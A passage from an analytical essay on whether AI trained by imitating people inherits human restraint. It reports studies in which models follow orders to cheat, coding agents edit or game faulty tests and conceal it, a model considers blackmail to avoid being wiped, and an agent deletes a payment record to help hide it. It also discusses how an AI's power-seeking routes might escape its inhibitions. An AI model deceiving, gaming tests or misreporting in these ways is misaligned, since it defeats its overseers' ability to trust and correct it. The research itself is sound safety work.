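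A high correlation means that models and people rank the cases similarly, though one group could still judge every case more strictly. It shows that models can recognize a violation, but not that they would avoid committing one.

### What chat training changes

Researchers have to compare a base model with its post-trained version to see what imitation contributed. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chat version had strong biases toward inaction and toward answering "no". The base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on people's responses in psychology experiments, did not.

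In this family of models, the exaggerated caution came from chatbot training, and both versions trained by imitation lacked it. The base model's result alone is weak evidence that it judged as people do, because a model that answered almost at random would also show no such bias. Centaur's result adds support because its training had taught it to answer as participants do.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison on a much larger scale. The team collected about 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. They then measured how well base and post-trained models from three families predicted the responses, using the negative log-likelihood of each one, the same quantity that behavioral cloning minimizes.

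The base model predicted human behavior better in almost every pairing. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they are growing. Among instruction-tuned models in the Qwen family, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. Post-trained models also give more uniform answers, which would make them worse at predicting varied human behavior, but Binz and colleagues found that this couldn't fully explain the gap.

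The gap was smallest in economic games, where temptation is most likely to matter. In these games, players typically decide how to share money or whether to trust each other. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives averages of 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for language tasks.

A model can become less human-like without becoming less restrained. For example, a model that never lies predicts people's occasional lies badly. Post-training could therefore widen the gap between a model and people by making the model either more or less honest than they are, and these averages don't distinguish the two.

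### The same dishonest instructions for people and models

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, directly compared the conduct of people and language models. In their main task, a person sees ten die rolls and reports each one, earning from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report for them. They then gave these instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, and later tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

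Some of the instructions asked the agent to cheat as much as possible by always reporting a 6. Human agents could earn five cents for every report that matched what the writer wanted, but they complied with only about 40% of the requests to cheat. Llama 3.3 complied with 79%, and each of the other three models with 98%. When the instructions asked for honesty, both people and models overwhelmingly reported honestly.

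In a second experiment, people earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings. A tax of 35% of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. Agents again made the declaration for them. The table shows what agents did when instructed to declare nothing.

| Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Language models | 35% | 4% | 61% |

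The models were fully honest exactly as often as people. Among those that were not, people often compromised by declaring part of the income, while the models nearly always followed the instructions in full. Köbis and colleagues suggest that models complied less here than with the die rolls because tax evasion is a familiar real-world wrong.

They also tested whether a warning would stop the models. A general reminder said that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. A more specific one said that misreporting the die rolls is dishonest, and a third prohibited misreporting under any circumstances. Each message appeared either in the system prompt, which a developer writes, or at the end of the user's instructions.

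GPT-4 became mostly honest under all six arrangements. The three newer models still usually cheated on the die rolls under five of them and stopped only when the outright prohibition came after the user's instructions. Across all four models, that prohibition cut the odds of cheating to less than a hundredth of what they had been. In the tax task, it cut them to about a seventeenth. Developers can't easily rely on this method, because someone would have to write a prohibition for every kind of task and add it to the requests of users who want to cheat. Köbis and colleagues gave these warnings only to the models, so it is unclear how much the warnings would have changed people's behavior.

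These results show that the models lacked one important human habit, refusing a dishonest order, but not which stage of training was responsible, because Köbis and colleagues tested no base models. A base model could have been asked to continue a transcript in which a human agent receives the same order. If it had cheated about 40% of the time, imitation would have passed on people's reluctance and later training would have removed it, whereas a rate of 98% would mean imitation had failed to pass it on. The chat models tested are also now old.

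A prompt can also lead newer models into dishonesty without ordering them to lie. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max, to fill in records such as tax returns and medical claims. The models distorted 1.2% of the records on average when the prompt gave them no reason to, and 24.8% when it included an internal reporting rule that conflicted with the facts. Raising the stakes had no consistent effect.

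People were less honest when they had to spell out less of the lie. When they reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. When they had to tell a simple machine what to report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. Similarly, a manager who would never tell an AI purchasing agent to invent a rival quote might still tell it to get the lowest possible price.

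### When a model's principles and its conduct differ

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested whether seven recent models behaved as they said they would. Ozer and Nti first described workplace dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut once in 700 dilemmas. When told to assume human impulses such as stress and self-preservation, they chose it 64 times in 700, and DeepSeek and Qwen gave almost all of those answers. These two models apparently portray a person under stress as less scrupulous than an AI assistant.

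The models then worked as coding agents on 20 small tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The instructions said to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Ozer and Nti counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to satisfy the faulty test.

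| Model | Tasks on which it cheated | Share of those in which it clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 and Kimi never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas, even when playing a stressed human. In that role, GPT-5.6 gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals, and fear of getting caught was never its main reason. But when the instructions said that a human auditor would review every change to the files, GPT-5.6's cheating fell from 97% to 75% and Kimi's fell from 95% to 43%. GPT-5.6 therefore behaved partly like someone who fears punishment, despite the moral reasons it had given in the dilemmas.

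The conflicting instructions probably caused some of the cheating. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence telling agents that the specification took priority and that they should leave the faulty test failing and report it, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. But confusion doesn't explain why so many agents didn't disclose their cheating. In 97% of the cheating cases, the agent recognized the conflict in its written reasoning, and in 34% it called its own approach a hack or cheating.

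*Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering leads models toward honesty in written dilemmas, for example when a manager praises someone for a colleague's work. The coding agents' behavior limits what one can conclude from this, because most of them cheated even though they also reasoned and knew what they were doing.

People also fail to live up to what they say, so models could have copied a gap between principles and conduct from them. Ozer and Nti tested no people, so their results don't show how many programmers would have quietly satisfied the faulty test.

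### Cooperation and punishment in groups

Rule-keeping also includes responding to people who break the rules, as the children did when a puppet played daxing wrongly. Economists study this with games in which each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to contribute to a shared fund. People typically contribute a lot at first and less as the game goes on. If players can pay to punish others, contributions usually rise.

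*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) had groups of language models play such games. The models played like people at the start, but ten of the eleven failed to reproduce the later decline in people's contributions. A simple formula, in which each player gives more when others do, reproduced the decline well, with contributions falling from 48% of each player's money to 7%.

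Punishment usually raises contributions among people, but when it was available to the models, final contributions fell in four of the nine for which the researchers could make the comparison. Contributions tended to fall furthest in the models that spent the most on punishing. Two Qwen models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

Human enforcement works partly because people use it sparingly. These models had evidently learned that cheats get punished, but not how much punishment keeps a group working together. The models resembled people at the start, which also suggests that single questions, such as most moral dilemmas, can make models look more human than they are.

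### The case for baselines and control conditions

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Several apes learned many signs, and one called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim.

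Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of scheming make similar mistakes. Many of these studies rely on striking anecdotes or judge a model against perfect behavior. No system behaves perfectly, so an occasional lapse doesn't show that a model has bad intentions. One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though they could just have been bad moves.

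Control conditions can rule out mundane explanations for a model's behavior. If a model sometimes keeps working after being told both to finish its work and to shut down, it may want to survive, or it may just handle contradictory instructions badly. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict in a harmless story. If the model wavers just as much when it is told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better, its wavering over shutdown is poor evidence that it wants to survive.

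They call for baselines in general, and a group of people doing the same task is the most useful kind for the dispute about imitation. A model that cheats as often as people do may have copied them faithfully, while one that cheats far more has not. Köbis and colleagues had such a group, but Ozer and Nti didn't. Ozer and Nti's added sentence about priorities was still a good control condition, because without it the cheating would have looked more deliberate than it probably was.

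Some researchers object that scheming could be catastrophic, so any sign of it deserves attention. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a serious risk is a reason to measure carefully, since weak claims would damage the field's credibility. They also accept that AI changes quickly enough to justify publishing some results before every control is in place. A model that behaves no worse than people may still be unsafe. A purchasing agent that lies no more often than a human buyer could deceive far more suppliers, because a firm can run thousands of copies.

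### What can distort the comparison

The training data probably includes descriptions of the die-roll task, which psychologists have used in hundreds of studies, and the tax task, which they have used for over forty years. A model could therefore match people's answers to a famous dilemma by repeating published ones. Familiarity with the test is a less likely explanation of the cheating that Köbis and colleagues found, because a model that recognized a test of honesty would, if anything, be more likely to report honestly. Researchers can reduce the problem by writing new material, as Ozer and Nti did with their coding tasks.

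A model may also notice someone is testing it, even if it has never seen the test before. Qi and colleagues found that telling models about the evaluation tended to reduce false records and the use of forbidden tools, though only weakly. The auditor had a larger effect on GPT-5.6 and Kimi. Tests may therefore make some models look more honest than they are in ordinary use. The same applies to people, who know they are in an experiment. Köbis and colleagues showed the die rolls on a computer screen, which tends to make participants more honest than rolling a die in private.

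Unlike people, a model has no use for money, and this difference is the hardest to remove. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on a set of tasks, with and without the promise of payment. Their average accuracy was 68.6% with the promise and 68.1% without it. When the prompt told the models to act as human participants, average accuracy was 68.6% in both conditions.

The human agents who refused to cheat for someone else gave up part of a bonus, while the models would have lost nothing by refusing. The missing incentive therefore can't explain why the models were more willing to cheat. But it makes a model's good behavior weaker evidence of restraint, because a model that reports a die roll honestly hasn't turned down anything it was trained to pursue. Passing a software test is probably closer to what money is for people, since developers often reward models for it during training.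 In the software tasks, five of the seven models cheated more often than not.

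## Whether human constraints extend to options no human has had

Human behavior can serve as a baseline only for things people can do. An AI purchasing agent could run as thousands of copies, write a different letter to each of a million people, or complete hundreds of deals before anyone has time to object. A familiar rule seems to cover each of these cases, but records of human behavior may not show what the rule requires there.

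Suppose two rival manufacturers buy steel through copies of the same AI model. Competitors aren't supposed to agree on prices, and human buyers who want to do so usually have to talk to each other. The two copies could arrive at the same low offer without communicating, because each can work out what the other will do. They haven't broken the rule if it only forbids secret agreements, but they have if its purpose is to protect suppliers from buyers who act as one. The human buyers' emails that the model learned from fit both readings, because people who harmed suppliers this way usually talked to each other to do it.

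Persuasion raises a similar problem. A salesperson may stress different things to different customers, and a politician may give millions of people the same speech, which opponents can then answer. An AI could write a truthful letter to each of a million voters, mentioning only what that voter will like. Writing those letters would take one person about 83 working years at ten minutes a letter. The training text contains arguments about targeted political advertising, but the people making them disagree.

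Speed may be the hardest case. The manufacturer's buyers email finance before accepting any quote above $50,000. If the agent places 400 orders of $49,000 each in one second, for 400 different parts that the factory needs, it spends $19.6 million without having to email finance. A human buyer would take months to place those orders, and finance would notice the growing total. The buyers never needed a rule about giving colleagues time to object, because their own pace gave colleagues that time.

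### Constraints that nobody tested

A buyer who has never sent more than 60 emails in a day might be following a limit of 100, a limit of 10,000, or no limit. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a method for inferring constraints from behavior, which shows which constraints an observer can hope to recover. The method starts with a map of the situation, a known goal and a set of demonstrations. It assumes that people usually choose efficient routes, then looks for prohibitions that would make the routes they actually took more likely.

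Suppose there are three routes across a room, taking 3, 5 and 8 steps, and people prefer fewer steps. The method gives each permitted route a probability proportional to e^(−steps). Ten people cross the room, and all take the 5-step route.

| | Nothing forbidden | 3-step route forbidden | 3-step and 8-step routes forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking the 3-step route | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of taking the 5-step route | 12% | 95% | 100% |
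| Chance of taking the 8-step route | 0.6% | 5% | 0% |
| Chance that all ten take the 5-step route | 1 in 1.8 billion | 62% | 100% |

Something is evidently keeping people off the 3-step route. But the data fit best if the 8-step route is forbidden too, and in general the best fit comes from forbidding everything that nobody did. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one prohibition at a time and stop when the next one barely improves the fit. With their threshold, the method would stop here after forbidding the 3-step route. It would treat the 8-step route as permitted, although the data give little evidence either way, because almost nobody would have taken that route even if it were allowed.

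The same thing happened in the paper's own test, in which simulated agents crossed a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right 100 times. The method found several real constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents heading right almost never have reason to make that move, so its absence was no evidence of a ban. Likewise, the office workers never had a workable way to take over their companies, so the fact that they didn't is no evidence of a constraint against it.

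The method also detected an obstacle that 16 volunteers walked around, although it wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden. To learn what the volunteers wanted, Scobee and Sastry first needed records of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. They also needed demonstrations with no violations. In the purchasing logs, a single bluff would rule out the constraint "never bluff", even though 980 of the 1,000 buyers kept to it.

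*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to actions with uncertain results and also estimates how much risk people tolerate. This could help interpret the margin people leave around a hazard, but it would not help find a hazard that nobody had any reason to approach.

A developer could accept the cautious answer and forbid the agent from doing anything people haven't done. That would rule out the 400 instant orders and the million letters, but would also stop it from reading 1,000 contracts overnight, which may be why the firm wanted the agent.

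### Reading danger from how carefully people act

Records of what people avoid may not show how bad each avoided thing would be. Buyers avoid both suppliers who deliver late and suppliers whose brakes fail, and the two look alike in a list of orders. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, propose using the fact that people become much more careful when a catastrophe is possible. They compare this to a young animal learning to fear a predator from its parent's reaction, without seeing another animal get eaten.

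The test of this idea was a game in which a player crosses a 4-by-6 grid with a cliff along one edge. Moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. The player can make this less likely by holding down the key longer, but loses points for doing so. At care level c, the player moves as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c), so each extra level halves the chance of a slip.

Suppose a player loses one point for each level and every slip means a fall. Going from level 8 to level 9 reduces the chance of falling by 1 in 512, and going from 9 to 10 reduces it by another 1 in 1,024. A sensible player who stops at level 9 must think a fall is as bad as losing between 512 and 1,024 points. One who stops at level 3 must think it is as bad as losing between 8 and 16. Both might follow the same route, so a log of their positions wouldn't distinguish them.

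Hanslope and Aitchison first gave a standard method 10,000 simulated runs with no information about care. It located the cliff but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. With the care levels included, ten runs by one of the researchers were enough to show that a fall was catastrophic, although the estimates varied considerably.

This requires a record of how careful people were, which the game provided directly. For real tasks, Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using a person's speed as a rough measure. Office records contain other clues. A buyer might accept a quote for paper in a minute but spend a week on a contract for brake parts and consult three lawyers. An imitator could learn that brakes are dangerous, even without a written rule.

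People are careful only about dangers they recognize. No person can send 400 orders in a second, so an AI trained to imitate people has no examples of anyone hesitating to do it. It may also be unclear which parts of human slowness matter for safety. When a person spends a week on a contract, some of that time goes to checking and some to typing, and the delay also gives colleagues a chance to object. An agent that works at machine speed has to know which of these it can safely skip. An imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure could avoid some mistakes, as long as it waits for the answer before acting.

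### Carlsmith's case for reliable rejection

If the records leave so much open, it matters how closely an AI has to match human standards. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that safety requires an AI to reliably reject "rogue" options (unintended ways of seeking power, such as resisting shutdown), but not to have perfectly human values.

Carlsmith was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with alien motives and that this will be fatal. Carlsmith thinks the motives may well be alien, and he accepts that the result could be worthless to people if an AI optimized the future extremely hard for slightly wrong values.

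But he thinks rejecting bad options is more like recognizing cats in photographs. An image classifier can label unfamiliar photographs correctly even though it works differently from a person and makes some errors that no person would. It would need a much more accurate concept of a cat to design the most catlike image possible. Similarly, an honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest thing to say.

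Carlsmith imagines an AI that has learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI could still be safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually encounters. Two honest people can also disagree about strange hypothetical cases without either being untrustworthy.

New options can turn strange hypothetical cases into real ones. Two people might have behaved identically in the past even though one thinks honesty means making no false statements and the other thinks it means never telling one person what you would hide from another. Only the first could write all million letters to voters. Both would still refuse to falsify the vote count, so Carlsmith's argument is more convincing for blatant power-seeking than for options whose wrongness is disputed.

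### What holds an agent back

In an earlier essay from February 2025, Carlsmith described four factors that determine whether going rogue makes sense for an agent. His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live on the run.

- Satisfaction is how happy she is with her best alternative, which is to keep doing her job.
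- Ambition is how much she wants the $10 million under those conditions.
- Inhibition is how much she minds the lying and stealing that success would require.
- Failure aversion is how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt, including getting caught.

With p as the chance of success, one simple way to combine them is that she steals if

p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction.

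Suppose her ambition is 100, her inhibition 30, her failure aversion 80 and her satisfaction 20. With a 50% chance of success, the left side is −5, so she stays honest. If her chance of success rises to 99%, the left side is 68.5 and she steals, although her character hasn't changed. At those odds, her inhibition would have to exceed about 79 to stop her.

Three of the people who walked past the bank fit this scheme. One had a conscience (inhibition), one feared prison (failure aversion), and one was content (satisfaction). An AI with better options than people have may be unlikely to get caught. Copied fear would then restrain it very little, and copied contentment would have to outweigh a much larger prize.

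So a lot depends on inhibition. Carlsmith's best guess is that developers shouldn't make inhibition absolute, as a side constraint would be, because an AI too afraid of breaking a rule would be much less useful. But if inhibition has a limit, a large enough prize can outweigh it.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Inhibitions can also fail because they block only some routes to a goal. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an AI whose goal is to make people happy. The AI plans to give them heroin. When its programmers penalize that, it switches to cocaine. When they ban it from administering any drugs, it plans to pay people to administer them. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the AI probably tried the banned behavior because it scored highly, so a close substitute may be just as dangerous.

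The purchasing agent might do something similar with options that human buyers never had. Suppose inventing a rival quote would save $40,000, so the firm bans false statements. The agent then has a copy of itself set up a shell company and submit a real quote that nobody intends to use, which saves $38,000. If the firm bans that too, the agent might truthfully mention a lower quote for an inferior part and let the supplier draw the wrong conclusion, which saves $35,000. Honest bargaining saves only $20,000, so the agent adopts it only after the firm has anticipated and banned every option that saves more.

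According to Arbital, this problem arises when the AI searches for whatever achieves its goal, there are too many similar options to list, and nobody can specify exactly what people value. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a designer can ban the center square and check that no other square serves the same purpose.

A pure imitator doesn't obviously meet the condition about searching. If the firm tells it not to bluff, it will do what a buyer would do given that instruction, which is usually to bargain honestly and pay a little more. Some people obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, and an imitator will copy them too. The danger is much greater if the imitator contains a planner that searches harder than the buyers did.

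Carlsmith considers this one of the biggest problems for his approach, especially if an AI has many ways to take over. Suppose its inhibitions have a 99% chance of blocking each route. If these chances were independent, the probability that at least one route was left unblocked would be 63% with 100 routes and over 99.99% with 1,000. In practice, a refusal to deceive people would block many routes at once, so the risk could be far lower. But even an AI with perfectly human scruples might find a route that violated none of them.

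This is why Carlsmith also wants developers to restrict what an AI can do. Yudkowsky and Soares worry particularly about new technology, and point out that natural selection shaped human desires long before there were condoms or ice cream. Carlsmith replies that developers may be able to train and test an AI at the level of intelligence it will have when deployed, so that it doesn't become smarter and gain dangerous options at the same time.

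Arbital recommends that AIs choose only from kinds of plans that people have actively approved. This resembles forbidding whatever people haven't done, and someone would have to approve each useful innovation. In the comments, Paul Christiano agreed that maximizing a goal while patching its bad solutions "looks totally doomed", but he expected that reasonable developers would not build such systems.

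### Writing characters that have no human model

Even where a human precedent exists, imitating it can give an AI the wrong attitude. People generally resist being killed or brainwashed, so an AI that imitated them faithfully would resist being switched off or retrained, which developers want it to accept.

Marks and colleagues list other useful traits that have few examples in fiction, such as coordinating with many copies of oneself, being comfortable without lasting memory and being uncertain about one's own nature. They propose adding characters with these traits to the training text. They see Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have, partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character for the model to draw on.

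The experiments with added stories and documents suggest that this can change behavior. Kutasov and colleagues also describe a model trained on conversations in which an assistant advised users on ethical dilemmas. In one example, the model learned that a company was about to wipe it and that the person responsible was having an affair. It considered five responses, including blackmail, and decided to comply because the company had made a legitimate decision. A conscientious employee might think about losing their job in much the same way, so the model had apparently extended a familiar human attitude to a situation no human has been in.

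A model can learn about a character without adopting it. After Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, the models still gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Also, if human records don't show whether copies of a model working for rival firms may offer the same price, the people who write the character have to decide.

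### Whether refusals carry over to new kinds of action

Researchers can't test a model on options that nobody has thought of, but they can test whether a refusal learned in conversation extends to tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models harmful requests concerning finance, health, education and law. They made each request once in ordinary chat and once with tools available, such as one for making wire transfers. The table shows how often a model that had refused a request in chat made an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The last column covers only cases where the model's instructions included safety reminders.

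| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after refusing in chat | With safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R looks safest partly because it rarely used tools. It made a call in response to only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions were also worded differently from the chat versions because they named particular tools, so the availability of tools may not explain the whole gap. All five models are well behind the frontier.

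Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all.

A model can even write a refusal and make the harmful tool call in the same turn. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal. In the same paper, fine-tuning on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none with tool calls, reduced harmful calls in three cases and preserved the harmless behavior tested. But it left one other model repeating tool-call text and made two others stop using tools even for harmless requests.

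Broader training seems to help. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with their newer methods. In another experiment, they added descriptions of tools to safety training conversations, although the tools were no use for the requests. The model then showed a small but significant improvement in tests where it acted as an agent.

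Newer models still apply restraint unevenly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 helped a founder close his company. At his request, it removed a $35,000 payment to him from a spreadsheet, after he called the entry outdated and said he didn't want it "floating around". It later refused to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment. Both requests would have helped him hide the same thing, but forging minutes is much easier to recognize as fraud than deleting a spreadsheet entry. The researchers were looking for failures, so the case doesn't show how common this is. In another run of the simulation, GPT-5.5 realized that a notice to investors would understate what they were owed, and refused to send it.

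## What imitators do when conditioned on expert or high-scoring behavior

A manufacturer that builds an AI purchasing agent usually wants it to perform like its best buyer rather than an average one. It can get closer to that without training the model on price, because a model trained to imitate 1,000 buyers has learned how both the good and the bad ones write. Some ways of getting the model to imitate the better buyers make it lie more often than the buyers did, and at least one makes it lie less.

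### Asking for the best buyers

Conditioning means giving a predictor an added fact and having it predict what would come next. Before training, the firm could write the buyer's ranking on price at the top of each email thread. The model would then learn, with the usual cloning loss, how the emails of high-ranking buyers differ from the rest. Once the agent is deployed, the firm would write "top tenth" at the top of each new thread.

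Bayes' rule gives the effect on any action:

p(action | situation, high return) = p(action | situation) × p(high return | situation, action) ÷ p(high return | situation)

"Return" is the total reward that follows, which here is the savings on price. The formula takes how often people take the action and adjusts it for how much more often than usual that action precedes success.

In the logs, 20 of the 1,000 buyers (2%) mislead suppliers when a bluff would help. If 8 of those 20 are among the 100 buyers who get the best prices, a dishonest buyer has a 40% chance of being in the top tenth, compared with 10% for buyers in general. The formula then gives the share of top buyers who bluff as 2% × 40% ÷ 10% = 8%. Asking the model to imitate a top buyer therefore quadruples the rate of bluffing, even though nobody asked for dishonesty and the imitation is still accurate.

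The 8% figure is invented, and the real one could be lower than 2% if honest buyers get better prices in the long run. The study of students' later careers suggests that success doesn't always select for bad conduct, but a firm that ranks its buyers on price alone selects for whatever lowers the price.

The formula also limits the damage conditioning can do. An action that no buyer would ever take still has a probability of zero. Since no action succeeds more than 100% of the time, conditioning on the top tenth can make an action at most ten times as likely.

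### Mistaking luck for skill

The best-known system that works this way is the Decision Transformer, from 2021. It learns to predict the next action from recorded attempts at a task, each a sequence of situations, actions and returns (the total reward still to come). An operator sets a target return and, after each action the model takes, subtracts the reward received. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as close to conditional behavior cloning and says the model inherits the limits of its dataset. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a far smaller network did as well on most of a standard set of simulated movement tasks, so the method's success seems to come from the conditioning rather than the transformer.

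The method can fail badly when results depend on chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which an agent has three actions that appear equally often in the training data. One always earns 1 point. Another earns 1 point half the time but loses enough the other half to average −2.5. The third never earns exactly 1 point. Among the recorded attempts that earned 1 point, two-thirds took the safe action and a third took the gamble. A model asked for 1 point therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. The losing gambles don't affect its prediction because they didn't earn 1 point.

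Asking the purchasing agent for high savings can remove the penalty for getting caught bluffing from the examples it imitates. Suppose it was trained on records of 1,000 negotiations, in which honest bargaining reliably saves $20,000. The buyer bargains honestly in 980 of them and bluffs in the other 20. Bluffing saves $40,000 in 12 cases, but in 8 the supplier finds out and the firm loses $100,000, so bluffing loses $16,000 on average. If the firm asks its agent for savings of $40,000, all 12 matching records are bluffs, so the agent bluffs every time. A human buyer who stays honest for fear of discovery is reacting to the 8 bad outcomes, which the request has filtered out.

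Conditioning on the top tenth of buyers raised bluffing to only 8%, because most top buyers were honest. But an imitator asked for a result that honest buyers never achieve has only dishonest buyers to copy. A language model that continues a billionaire's memoir may have a similar problem, since founders who made the same bets and went bankrupt seldom publish memoirs.

To avoid confusing luck with skill, Paster and colleagues group recorded attempts so that the groups reflect the agent's actions and not its luck. They then label each attempt with its group's average return. On a scale where 1.0 is the best possible average, this raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

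Applied to the buyers, the repair would make honest bargaining the best choice, because it averages $20,000 while bluffing loses money on average. But if suppliers caught only 1 bluff in 20, bluffing would average $33,000 and the repaired agent would bluff, because the repair makes it account for the losses from getting caught but gives it no other reason to be honest.

### Beating the players it copied

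A model can also outperform everyone it imitated without being conditioned on success. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next move in human chess games from Lichess. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models received the games as text, without board images or a list of rules.

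The key setting was the sampling temperature, which controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it learned. Lower temperatures favor the likelier moves, and near zero the model nearly always plays the most likely one. At 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 would normally score about 95% against one rated 1000.

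This happens because people make different mistakes. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among six blunders, each blunder has a probability of 10%. A model that always plays the most likely move will then play the best one, even though most of the players it copied blundered. Zhang and colleagues show that low-temperature sampling amounts to a majority vote among the players. They also prove that at a temperature of 1, if all the players are equally likely to have supplied the data in any position, the model can't beat the best of them, because it performs at their average.

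The vote helps only if the best choice usually wins it. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above that level. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player resembles a stronger one who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated one in more than random mistakes. Moves in the 1500 dataset were also less varied. Even the model trained on the weakest players improved only modestly on most moves, and its gain came largely from a few positions where a blunder would have done serious damage. Zhang and colleagues say their result gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

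Exceeding people in this way helps restraint when misconduct is rare. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results. If bluffing were a single choice, this would cut the buyers' rate from 2% to 0.04%, and the top tenth's from 8% to 0.75%. But a low temperature also makes common misconduct more frequent. If 60% of buyers exaggerated their firm's next order, the agent would do so 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and almost always at a temperature near zero. And once a thread contains a false quote, another lie may be the most likely continuation, in which case a low temperature would make the agent more likely to keep lying.

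*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two further ways an imitator can surpass its sources. It also confirms the voting effect outside chess, using made-up facts about fictional people and places. A model trained on the writing of 100 simulated experts, who each knew only 20% of the facts and erred independently, got more than 80% right.

People often share the same misconceptions, and a vote among them preserves these. Abreu and colleagues point out that a model can still do better than any one person if people write mostly about what they know, because it learns law mainly from lawyers and cryptography mainly from cryptographers. It may also combine facts known to different people. One buyer might know that a supplier runs short of cash every March, and another might know of a contract clause that ruins a supplier who delivers late. An agent that used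 both facts could bankrupt the supplier and buy its machines cheaply. The logs wouldn't show whether either buyer would have refused, because neither knew enough to do it.

### Quantilizers and their limit on harm

None of these methods tells the firm in advance how much misconduct it will get. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a design that does set a limit, which she called a quantilizer. It has three steps:

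1. List the available actions and weight each by how likely a human is to take it.
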